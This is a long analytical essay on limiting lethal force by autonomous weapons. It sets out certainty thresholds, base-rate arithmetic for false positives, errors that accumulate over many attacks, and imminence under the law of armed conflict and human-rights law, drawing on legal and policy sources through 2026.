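# Limiting Lethal Force by Autonomous Robots: Rules Based on the Probability and Imminence of Harm

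## What robots that can kill are, and why limit them by risk

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A person switches it on and gives it a target profile, which is a set of sensor characteristics that the system treats as indicating a target, such as a heat signature or the speed and direction of an incoming missile. When the sensors and software detect a match, the system attacks. The person who launched the weapon knows roughly what kind of thing it will hit, but not which particular object or person, nor exactly when or where.

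Autonomous weapons have existed for decades, mostly for use against missiles and aircraft. Newer ones are cheap, mobile and able to recognise more kinds of target. Governments, lawyers and engineers disagree about how to constrain them. One approach is to limit them by risk, allowing a machine to use lethal force only when it has identified the target with enough certainty, the danger is imminent enough, and the expected harm to others is low enough.

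### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense, whose Directive 3000.09 of January 2023 covers any weapon system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) compares this wording with two others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same words in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The chair of the treaty talks in Geneva proposed a version in June 2026 under which the system must also "identify" the target. The three definitions share a core, though lawyers still dispute how much of the targeting process "select" covers. Tan (2026) is more pessimistic, writing in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no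 one can agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

The word "autonomous" can mislead. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote in a 2017 collection from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, that to a philosopher autonomy implies moral agency and free will, which no robot had. To a roboticist it means only that people have delegated a decision to a machine they programmed beforehand. The definition also doesn't require artificial intelligence. The ICRC reads it as including land mines, because the victim sets off the mine without anyone making a decision at that moment. A weapon can also use AI for navigation or surveillance without being autonomous in this sense, as the ICRC explains elsewhere.

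The definition excludes remotely piloted weapons, because a person watches through the camera, picks the target and fires. It also excludes software that only advises people. Project Maven, a US military programme, detects and classifies objects in drone video and satellite images, and Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data to suggest targets. Sari draws the line at physical effect. Advisory software produces assessments and recommendations, and at least one human decision stands between its output and any use of force. This distinction is clear in law but can be small in practice, since, as Sari also points out, automation sometimes leaves the person with little to do except confirm.

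Some weapons come close to being autonomous but are not classed as such. The US directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if an operator selects the individual target or specific group of targets and the weapon then homes in. The ICRC also excludes weapons that merely lock on to a target someone has already chosen.

### Existing systems and plans

The standard example of an autonomous weapon is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends US Navy ships against missiles and aircraft. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. According to Sari, it searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and assesses the result with no operator input during the engagement, because an incoming missile leaves little time for a person to approve each shot. Loitering munitions, a more mobile kind, circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it.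 Israel's Harpy, for example, homes in on the emissions of air-defence radars. Armed sentries are guns on fixed mounts that watch a border or perimeter through cameras and heat sensors. Israeli and South Korean firms built the best-known models, and their users have generally kept a person in charge of the decision to fire. Where police have killed with a robot, an officer controlled it remotely, so it was not an autonomous weapon.

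A strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 came closer to what critics fear. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by *The New York Times*, says operators are thought to have programmed the drone to fly to a gas station, where its software was to pick the final target, probably a propane tank, from the kinds of object it had learned to recognise. The drone never reached the tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded, killing three civilians. Although a person chose the gas station, the drone counts as autonomous under the definitions above because its software was to choose the final target.

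The evidence for this is good but indirect. Ukrainian officials and experts inferred autonomy from the absence of antennas and radio signals, a small commercial computer on board similar drones, and code listing the kinds of target. The newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, though not necessarily the first such deaths anywhere.

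As of December 2026, most autonomous weapons in service still shoot at objects. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and that an operator who can intervene supervises almost all of them in real time. In the war in Ukraine, according to Meduza, machine vision works at scale only in the last stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target, but both sides are testing drones that choose for themselves. Whether autonomous weapons are already in battlefield use depends partly on what one counts. ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026), a news item from August, states that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any such use, while the ICRC's position paper calls it a reality. Probably the paper counts mines and ship guns and the news item does not. The US has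 the most visible plans. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Within days the Army created an autonomy command of its own (Demarest 2026, *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*). A Pentagon memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operation. The Pentagon wants legislation from Congress, but according to the memo the secretary can delegate existing authorities if none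 comes. The command's approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build cost-effective unmanned systems rapidly and at scale, with no mention of when they may fire.

### Two bodies of rules

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, permits attacks on enemy fighters because of their status. The enemy may attack a barracks far behind the front even when the soldiers inside are asleep and threaten nobody. The main exceptions protect people who are out of the fight because they are wounded, sick or surrendering. Civilians are also protected, except while they take a direct part in hostilities.

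Law-enforcement rules, the human-rights rules on force outside combat, start from the opposite presumption to the law of armed conflict. They allow killing only to protect life against a grave and close threat. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) summarises the standard as force "only when absolutely necessary, as a measure of last resort". A person's status or past conduct is not enough. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* says that human-rights law requires force to be justified against each person individually, while the law of armed conflict leaves some scope for "categorical killing".

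Suppose a robot is guarding a fence and a man with a rifle walks towards it. In war, whether the robot may lawfully kill him depends mainly on whether he is an enemy fighter who has not surrendered. In peacetime, his rifle and even his membership of a violent gang would do little to justify killing him. The robot could lawfully do so only if he were about to kill or gravely injure someone and nothing short of lethal force could stop him.

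An imminence test allows force only when the threatened harm is so close that force is needed now to prevent it. The law requires this test in law enforcement, so a machine without one would be unlawful from the start. In combat, the test is optional when the target is an enemy fighter. A state could still adopt it as policy, giving up some lawful attacks so that the machine fires only at people who are visibly attacking someone. That might be sensible if the machine can identify a person's actions better than their status, although surrender and self-defence can also be hard for sensors to identify.

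Much of the debate treats these machines as weapons of war, so the stricter rules on force outside war are easy to overlook. The Geneva Academy holds that the law of armed conflict would never be the only legal framework for autonomous weapons and in many instances would not be the main one. The ICRC warns that systems built to attack people in war could pass to police and other security forces, whose use of them would probably violate human-rights law. Amnesty International (2024) calls the challenges of using them in policing "intractable". According to Human Rights Watch, such systems could not easily distinguish peaceful protesters from violent ones, or determine when force is appropriate and how much to use. Heyns, the UN's former investigator on unlawful killings, discussed autonomous weapons in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, which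 is mainly about police use of lethal force.

### The parts of a risk-based rule

In its simplest form, a risk-based rule sets three conditions, and all of them must hold before the machine may fire:

- *p* ≥ *c*, where *p* is the estimated probability that the target is lawful and *c* is the certainty threshold, the minimum below which the machine may not use force.
- *t* ≤ *T*, where *t* is the estimated time until the threatened harm occurs and *T* is the longest delay that still counts as imminent.
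- *h* ≤ *H*, where *h* is the expected harm to other people (each possible harm multiplied by its probability, then added up) and *H* is the most that the rule allows.

The conditions apply separately, so a very good score on one cannot make up for a bad score on another. A machine with 99.9% confidence in its target is still not allowed to fire into a crowd. In combat, a state could drop the condition on time and stay within the law. It could not drop the other two altogether, because attackers must always distinguish lawful targets from civilians and must not cause excessive incidental harm, which is harm to civilians or civilian objects from an attack aimed at a lawful target. The law does not express either duty as a number, so *c* and *H* are additions to it.

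The conditions have no effect unless some mechanism enforces them. Arkin proposed an ethical governor, a software component that checks each proposed use of lethal force against coded rules and can block it. His prototype could block attacks that violated prohibitions drawn from the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, and a human commander also had to order the attack.

Someone also has to choose the limits *c*, *T* and *H*, which sensors cannot measure, and check that the machine's estimates are reliable. Setting *c* at 95% rather than 99%, for instance, means deciding how many wrongful engagements (attacks on people or objects that were not lawful targets) a state will accept. An engineer who picks the figure without instructions makes that decision for everyone else.

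Arkin's main argument in UNODA for expecting a robot to keep to such limits better than a soldier is about self-preservation. A soldier who is unsure whether an approaching figure is hostile may die by waiting. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire when identification is uncertain, even if it gets destroyed as a result. Arkin adds that anger and fear will not distort a robot's judgement. I see no flaw in the self-preservation argument, but it shows only that a robot doesn't have to fire early to protect itself.

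It leaves open whether the robot can tell when it should. Arkin was describing future machines, and in 2017 he estimated that this kind of ethical software was a decade or two away from battlefield use. The ICRC doubts that the central estimate can be complete even in principle, because the legal definitions of a combatant and a military objective require judgements of context and value that "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula".

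The Zaporizhzhia strike shows how the conditions differ. A high certainty threshold might have made no difference, because the software could have correctly identified the propane tank without establishing that a tank at a city gas station was a lawful target. A limit on expected harm to others is more relevant to this strike, provided that the estimate included the chance of the drone hitting something on the way.

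### A ban, or the commander's judgement

A flat ban needs no estimates from the machine. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with any whose target profile represents people. This would outlaw even a robot that almost never attacked the wrong person. Such a ban is probably easier to enforce, because inspectors would have to establish only what a weapon targets, not whether its probability estimates are accurate. Anti-personnel land mines offer a precedent, since states first tried restrictions and precautions, and many later moved to a full prohibition. But a ban would also exclude the cautious robot that Arkin hopes for, and a frightened soldier might take its place.

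The ICRC would also prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict or explain, and would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and situation. These restrictions reduce risk too, but people apply them before launch and to whole categories. For example, the ICRC would allow the weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A warship remains a military object, whereas a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target then but not by the time of the strike.

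Leaving everything to the commander has the advantage of fitting existing law, which places the duties of care on the people who plan or decide upon an attack. The officer knows the mission and the surroundings and, unlike software, can answer for the result. But at activation, the officer does not know which object or person will trigger the strike. The ICRC concludes that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, throughout the area and for the whole time it is active, and concedes that they can do so only under strict constraints. A check inside the machine at the moment of the strike can use information the officer did not have at launch, such as a bus that has just pulled up beside a targeted tank.

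## How certain a machine must be about its target

Someone has to set the certainty threshold *c* before a machine can compare its estimate *p* with it. The law of armed conflict provides only a rule about doubt, written with soldiers in mind, and states have disagreed for nearly fifty years about how much doubt triggers that rule.

### The rule on doubt

The rule comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined, though the United States has not. Under Article 50, when there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 makes a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship.

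Armies have never applied Article 50 literally. Doing so would forbid almost any attack on a person out of uniform, because some doubt nearly always remains. Schmitt and Schauss show in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) that the drafters did not specify how much doubt makes a person count as a civilian. Australia wanted a person to count as a civilian until his status was "otherwise established". Belgium and the United Kingdom wanted the protection to end once there were reasonable grounds to suppose that he was about to commit a hostile act. The conference adopted neither proposal. Schmitt and Schauss do find general agreement that, at a minimum, an attacker may not act on speculation.

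Above that minimum, sources differ on how much certainty is required. The British military manual gives people the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial", and adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. An expert manual on air warfare refers to the level of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold back. ICRC guidance from 2009 calls for the certainty "that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances", given the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would do to the attacker's forces or to protected people.

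The US military long denied that any presumption of civilian status existed. In July 2023 it revised its *Law of War Manual* to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at West Point, criticise the revision in Articles of War's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (2023). They point out that Article 50 applies only once doubt has arisen, whereas under the manual soldiers must treat everyone as a civilian from the outset. They also note that the drafters of Article 50 deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered", to avoid confusion with the formal presumption that protects captured fighters. In Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, a military lawyer complains that nobody can tell a commander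 "what degree of certainty is required to overcome that presumption".

A soldier can handle this vagueness better than a program can. Software that estimates probabilities must start with an estimate of how likely a person is to be a fighter before it uses any sensor data, and the choice of that starting estimate can matter more than the quality of the sensors.

### "Reasonable certainty" and "near certainty"

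When the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq began, US rules of engagement required "positive identification", defined as "reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target", rather than setting a numerical threshold. Israel said that it applied reasonable certainty in Gaza in 2014, according to Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting*. The article argues that the phrase could mean anything from clear and convincing evidence to something close to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

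"Near certainty" comes from counterterrorism policy, and presidents have changed its scope several times. The White House's *Presidential Policy Guidance* of May 2013, issued under Barack Obama, required near certainty that the person was "in fact the lawful target", that the person was at the place of the strike, and that no non-combatant would be hurt. Donald Trump replaced this guidance in 2017 with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets*, which still required near certainty that no non-combatant would be hurt. The government blacked out how sure US forces must be that the target is present in the released text, but according to Just Security, the reported standard is reasonable certainty.

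The 2017 rules also allowed variations. Joe Biden suspended them on taking office, and his officials found that the rules for certain countries often required near certainty only that women and children would not be harmed, and accepted reasonable certainty for civilian men, as Common Dreams (2021) reported from *The New York Times*. Biden's own memorandum of October 2022, whose declassified text Kokotakis (2023) describes, required near certainty that a strike would harm no civilians, and the president's approval for strikes outside conventional war zones. Trump rescinded the memorandum on 30 January 2025. The White House's *Use of Military Force and Related National Security Operations* (2026) confirms that his first-term rules have been the policy since then.

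These standards mix two questions that a machine's designers have to keep separate: whether a particular wanted person is present, and whether whoever is present may lawfully be attacked. Just Security observes that lowering the standard for presence raises no legal problem by itself. If everyone in a camp is an enemy fighter, the law permits an attack on the camp whether or not the wanted man is there. Only the second question matters for *p*. A 99% face-recognition match may establish who someone is, but it does little to show that he is a fighter or that he has not surrendered.

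The phrases may also constrain less than they seem to. Since September 2025 the US military has attacked boats that it says belong to drug traffickers designated as terrorists. Sara Jacobs, a member of Congress, told The Intercept (2025) that officials had said the government could not hold or try the survivors of one strike because it lacked the evidence. If the evidence was too weak to detain the survivors, it is hard to see what level of certainty justified the attack, although the comparison is imperfect because courts demand a kind of proof that armies never have.

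### A sliding scale, and a machine that needs a number

Schmitt and Schauss think it is a mistake to look for one correct level of certainty. In their view, an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. They express this as an inequality, under which an attack on an uncertain target is lawful when

*value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it*

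The desired effect is the change in the fighting that the attacker wants, such as disrupting the enemy's command, rather than the death itself. Its probability depends on whether the attacker has identified the target correctly, whether the strike will kill, and whether the death will produce the effect. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of an insurgent commander who may be inside a building. Live video of him walking in is better evidence than an informant's report several days old. He is more likely to survive in a concrete building than in a wooden one. If his group would quickly find an able replacement, killing him may achieve little. On the other side of the inequality, the probability of unintended harm is the chance of misidentification multiplied by the chance that the strike kills. Schmitt and Schauss conclude that an attack on a sufficiently important target may be justified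 despite a significant likelihood of misidentification, while the same doubt might rule out an attack on a low-ranking fighter.

They present the inequality as a way to organise a commander's thinking and insist that nobody should calculate with it, because its quantities "defy clear quantification". They leave it to the "reasonable" commander and others involved in the attack to decide when certainty is sufficient.

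Just Security also describes a sliding scale, but one that depends more on what the attacker can find out. Officials who plan a strike weeks ahead, with plentiful intelligence and several chances to attack, should be close to certain, while an infantryman under fire needs much less certainty. The article draws here on John Merriam, a US Army lawyer.

It isn't obvious where a robot belongs on this scale. The law tolerates doubt from soldiers on the ground mainly because they are in danger and in a hurry. As Arkin argues, an unmanned machine has no life of its own to protect, so the British allowance for the safety of troops would not apply unless the machine was guarding someone. A loitering munition with hours of fuel left can often look again. This suggests holding such machines to something near the headquarters standard. A ship's gun facing a missile has only seconds to respond, but it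 is much less likely to encounter a civilian.

Under the ICRC's wording, the required certainty is whatever "can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances", so a machine with poor sensors and no radio link could seem to qualify for a lower standard than a well-equipped one. That would be perverse, because the people who launched the machine chose those circumstances. It would make more sense to ask what certainty they could have achieved by using a better system or by waiting.

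A program that compares *p* with a threshold needs a number for that threshold, even if Schmitt and Schauss are right that the law has no fixed one. The commander could set it for each mission, and Arkin's ethical governor has a variable for this. The software could instead calculate *c* from the value of the target, but it would then have to judge military value, which Schmitt and Schauss say cannot be put into figures. Another option is a table of fixed standards, such as the one they describe from Geoffrey Corn, a law professor, who borrows the tiers of proof that US courts apply to police searches and to evidence at trial. He would accept reasonable suspicion for enemy soldiers and military equipment, probable cause for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who are taking part in the fighting. For attacks on unconventional enemies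 away from active battlefields, he would require something like clear and convincing proof.

Corn's tiers would be the easiest to build into a machine, though someone would still have to translate "probable cause" into a percentage, which US courts have generally declined to do. A cautious state could also set *c* for the most doubtful situation the machine might face and use that figure everywhere, which would rule out some lawful attacks. All of these figures would be policy, and meeting one would not by itself mean the machine had complied with the law, since a commander might still have had good reason to doubt the target.

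### Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

The simplest way to choose *c* is to compare the two possible mistakes, which are attacking a civilian and sparing a fighter. Let *B* be what a correct attack gains compared with holding fire, and *C* what a wrongful one costs, measured in the same units. The machine is right with probability *p* and wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Force does better on average than holding fire only if

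*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *C* to *B*. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold is 90%, and a ratio of 99 gives 99%. Conversely, a state that sets *c* at 95% is acting as if a wrongful attack were 19 times as bad as a correct one is good.

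This is a simplified form of the inequality in Schmitt and Schauss. If the strike is equally likely to kill a fighter or a civilian, that probability cancels. If a fighter's death also fully achieves the desired effect, the inequality reduces to the formula above. If the death would achieve only part of the effect, the threshold is higher. For example, if it would achieve half, *B* halves, a ratio of 9 becomes 18, and the threshold rises from 90% to about 95%. Schmitt and Schauss would object to using their inequality this way, and they would have a fair point about the inputs, since nobody can measure *B* and *C*. But the arithmetic still shows what threshold a given choice of *c* implies.

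The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the ratio is 9 and the machine is 95% sure, which is above the threshold. Firing now is worth 0.95*B* − 0.05 × 9*B*, or 0.5*B*. If a second look would settle whether the target is a fighter, and the fighter would still be there, waiting is worth 0.95*B*, nearly twice as much. Waiting is better unless the chance of losing the fighter in the meantime is above about 47%. A machine that fires as soon as *p* passes *c* would therefore fire too early in many situations, even by its own ratio. The law similarly requires doing everything feasible to verify a target.

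Someone has to set the ratio. In US counterterrorism policy, presidents have set the standard, part of which is still secret, and the 2017 White House rules preserve the president's power to authorise exceptions. For an autonomous weapon, by default, an engineer would probably pick a figure that makes the system perform well in tests. That seems the worst arrangement, because the engineer neither answers for the mission nor knows where it will take place. A commander knows more about the mission but also has a strong interest in its success. It would probably be best for a government to publish a minimum and let commanders raise it but not lower it. The civilians who would bear most of the risk have no vote under any of these arrangements, but publication would at least let them and others see how the state has weighed their lives.

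### Whether killing an innocent person can have a price

Many people will feel that the ratio is the wrong kind of thing to choose. It is particularly difficult for deontologists, who hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they lead to better results. Soldiers in war seldom know for sure who is innocent, so a rule against taking any risk of killing an innocent person would forbid fighting at all.

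Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, considers two solutions. One is a fixed threshold like the "beyond a reasonable doubt" standard for criminal punishment, which he thinks faces insurmountable obstacles. The other, which he finds more promising, is to fit deontological ethics into decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. One weakness of a fixed threshold is that it ignores the consequences of holding fire. A 95% threshold would equally protect two people who are each 94% likely to be attackers, even if one is carrying a pistol towards an empty shed and the other a bomb towards a crowded school.

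Decision theory can represent both this difference and the deontologist's view that killing is worse than failing to prevent a death. Suppose killing an innocent person counts nine times as heavily as letting one die. If the suspected attacker would otherwise kill one person, the threshold for shooting him is 90%. If he would kill five, it falls to 9/14, about 64%. If he would kill twenty, it is 9/29, about 31%, so the machine could shoot someone who is probably innocent.

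Very few people would accept that last result, and it is the best reason to set a minimum level of certainty. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, forbids soldiers to kill anyone they do not reasonably believe to be a combatant, however much an attack might gain. Above this minimum, the required certainty depends on the harm each possible mistake would do. It rises steeply as the stakes fall, because killing an innocent person is worse than sparing a dangerous one. Schmitt and Schauss report how Haque applies this to three armed men. If the men pose no immediate threat, a soldier must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents, which is Haque's highest level of certainty. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, being "reasonably confident" is enough. If they seem about to attack a substantially greater number, reasonable belief is enough.

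Schmitt and Schauss reject this scheme because it brings moral philosophy into the law, and they prefer to balance military and humanitarian considerations directly. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) accepts a floor but would define it as a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the person is more likely than not a combatant. It argues that the floor already accounts for the difference between killing and letting die, so counting that difference again above the floor is double-counting. It adds that even if this were not double-counting, the difference should carry little weight when combatants owe special duties to one another. This last argument is weaker for robots, because a soldier may owe it to his comrades to shoot a probable attacker, but no comrade is in danger when a machine is alone in a field.

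A floor of just over 50% would be very permissive for a machine that attacks many people, though it would still rule out the 31% case. Combined with the cost formula, the rule becomes

*c* = the larger of the floor and *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Requiring a minimum level of certainty answers part of the worry about weighing lives against military gain, because no gain, however large, can then justify attacking someone who is probably a civilian. Above that minimum, a ratio seems unavoidable. Anyone who permits attacks at less than complete certainty accepts some wrongful deaths in return for something else, even if they don't state the ratio. A deontologist can still say that the ratio marks the limit of what is permitted, and doesn't imply that a state acting within it has done nothing regrettable.

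A high probability alone may also not be enough to justify killing. Suppose intelligence indicates that 95% of the men in a valley are fighters. A machine with a threshold of 90% could then shoot any man there without observing anything else about him. Haque adds a second condition that may rule this out. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise his later book, the evidence must clearly favour the conclusion that the person is a lawful target, and it must also be weighty or reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives a similar example of a soldier who takes someone for a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, is treating him. The soldier may be right, but only by luck, since the charity treats fighters too. Devitt suggests that an armed drone that normally relies on several independent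 ways of identifying targets might have to withdraw if it lost its communications and had only its own camera.

This means the machine should have evidence about the individual as well as the group. The US has already targeted people by group. In its "signature strikes", drone crews attacked men whose behaviour fitted a pattern associated with terrorism, without knowing who they were. In a 2019 policy note for Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, Maya Brehm wrote that such categories did not match the legal definitions closely enough and made civilian men of military age easier to attack. According to Brehm, detecting a firearm would not be enough either, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location.

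### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose a state sets a threshold of 90% and buys a detector that is right 95% of the time. Whether a person the detector flags is a permissible target depends on the base rate, the share of lawful targets among everything the system observes.

In a town of 20 fighters and 980 civilians, a detector that correctly classifies 95% of each group would flag 19 fighters and 49 civilians. The probability that a flagged person is a fighter would then be 19 in 68, or 28%. A machine that attacked everyone the detector flagged would kill more than two civilians for each fighter.

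The same detector gives very different results in other places:

| Share of fighters among the people observed | Probability that a flagged person is a fighter |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 0.2% | 4% |

To reach 90% in the town while still catching 19 fighters, the detector could flag only about two of the 980 civilians, a false-positive rate near 0.2% and less than a twentieth of its actual rate. A threshold of 99% would require a rate near 0.02%, or about one civilian in 5,000. Improving the detection of fighters would barely help, since catching all 20 would raise the probability only from 28% to 29%.

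A second detector helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two detectors that are each right 95% of the time would both flag about 18 of the fighters and between two and three of the civilians, which raises the probability that a person flagged by both is a fighter to 88%. A third would raise it above 99%. But real sensors often make the same mistakes. If a farmer's shovel looks like a rifle in one drone's camera, it will probably look like one in another's, so the second detector adds almost no information.

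A similar problem can arise with vehicles. Articles of War's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), by the law professor Charles Trumbull, describes a hypothetical loitering munition that identifies armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for one. If it patrolled an area with 10 armoured vehicles and 100 school buses, it would flag about 10 of each, so despite its 99% accuracy, a flagged vehicle would be about as likely to be a bus as a military target.

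Trumbull would handle this through the conditions of use. Operators could launch the weapon at night, when children are unlikely to be on the buses, and program it to stay at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are parked. Launching at night reduces *C*, the cost of a mistake, and avoiding schools changes the base rate, though neither improves the detector. If avoiding schools removed all but five of the buses from the weapon's view, the probability that a flagged vehicle was military would rise from about 50% to 95%. This is a good argument for choosing carefully where a weapon may operate, which would probably do more for civilians than a modest improvement in the software. This approach depends on operators knowing where the schools are and on drivers parking where the operators expect.

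Article 36 is wary of such measures when the targets are people. If an army orders civilians to leave an area so that its machines can operate there, it may come to expect anyone who stays to show that they are not a target. The arithmetic supports this concern. An operator who believes that half the people left in the town are fighters will be 95% certain that a person the detector flags is a fighter. If many families could not or would not leave and the true share of fighters is still 2%, the actual probability is 28%. The detector's output would not reveal this mistake, because it comes from the operator's assumption about who stayed.

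The doubt rule can therefore fail before the sensors detect anything. A program that starts with a high assumed share of fighters in effect reverses the presumption of civilian status, even if its stated threshold is very strict. That assumed share deserves at least as much scrutiny as *c*, and probably needs its own upper limit that operators can raise only on evidence. The machine's calibration, meaning how well its stated probabilities match outcomes, has to be tested at the base rate of fighters where the weapon will operate.

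### Errors that add up over many attacks

A state that buys autonomous weapons is planning for many attacks, but a certainty threshold applies to each attack separately. Suppose each attack is 99% certain to hit a lawful target and the errors are independent. Over 100 attacks, the expected number of wrongful attacks is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

If a machine is 90% certain of its target in each of 100 attacks, the expected number of wrongful engagements is ten, and at least one is virtually guaranteed. At 99.9% certainty, the chance of at least one falls to about 10%, but it rises to 63% over 1,000 attacks. To keep it below 5% over 100 attacks, a state would need about 99.95% certainty each time, which corresponds to a cost ratio of nearly 2,000. These figures are somewhat pessimistic if 99% is the threshold, because certainty would be higher than that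 in many attacks. If certainty averaged 99.5%, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement in 100 attacks would be 39%.

The total matters more on some moral views than on others. On a purely decision-theoretic view, if each attack is worth its risk, then so are a hundred of them. The total is harder to accept for someone who holds that a state must not knowingly kill innocent people. No single attack at 99% certainty breaks that rule, but an official who authorises a thousand of them can be practically sure that some of the dead will be civilians. Armies have always been in this position, but with human soldiers the decisions are spread among thousands of people, none of whom sees every decision. An official who approves a fleet of machines with a known threshold makes one decision that covers every attack, and can work out the expected number of wrongful attacks beforehand. It seems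 reasonable to expect officials to do this and to take that number into account when setting *c*.

The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. Every machine in a fleet may run the same software, so a flaw that makes one mistake a shovel for a rifle will affect them all. For a given average error rate, this makes a campaign with no wrongful engagements more likely, but it also makes a campaign with dozens more likely, perhaps all in one farming district at harvest time. A soldier may learn from such a mistake, and his comrades may not share it, whereas a fleet will repeat it until someone examines who was killed, notices the flaw and withdraws the software.

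## Imminence and last resort

The certainty threshold governs whom a machine may attack, but not when. A guard who is 95% sure that a man will attack in an hour can lock the gate, call for help or talk to him, and the law generally expects the guard to try. Shooting the man now would fail the imminence test, because the attack is an hour away. It would also fail the test of necessity, or last resort, which requires that nothing less harmful would work. The two tests usually give the same result, since an attack seconds away leaves few alternatives. They give different results when force today is the only way to prevent a distant harm, or when an attack is imminent but the defender could leave.

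### States, police and soldiers

The strictest wording of the imminence requirement comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada when British forces destroyed it in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later insisted that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". According to Ferzan's *Defending Imminence*, lawyers still dispute whether a state may strike first even against a threat this imminent. After 11 September 2001 the US government wanted a looser reading, because an enemy with weapons of mass destruction might give no warning. It defended the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly on this ground. When a US drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, critics objected that the threat had not seemed imminent. Oakley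 (2020), in *Through the Looking Glass*, disagrees with their focus and thinks that imminence is relevant but that the key factor is whether the state needs to respond to the threat.

Robots will not decide whether a state goes to war, but an armed robot used outside combat would come under police law, which also requires imminence and last resort. Under the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), officers may fire at people in only a few situations, chiefly against an "imminent threat of death or serious injury", and only when milder means are insufficient. They may kill intentionally only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". They must try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and must identify themselves and give a warning, with enough time for the person to heed it, unless that would endanger someone or be clearly pointless.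 The principles are not a treaty, but the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life* notes that many of the key rules are widely regarded as binding.

The European Court of Human Rights also looks at what happened before a shooting. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three IRA members who they believed were about to detonate a car bomb. The three were unarmed and had no detonator. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995) the court accepted that the soldiers honestly thought they had to fire, but found that Britain had violated the right to life in the way it ran the operation. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar and had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. If a robot had fired the shots, the same reasoning would apply to the people who deployed it and supplied its information.

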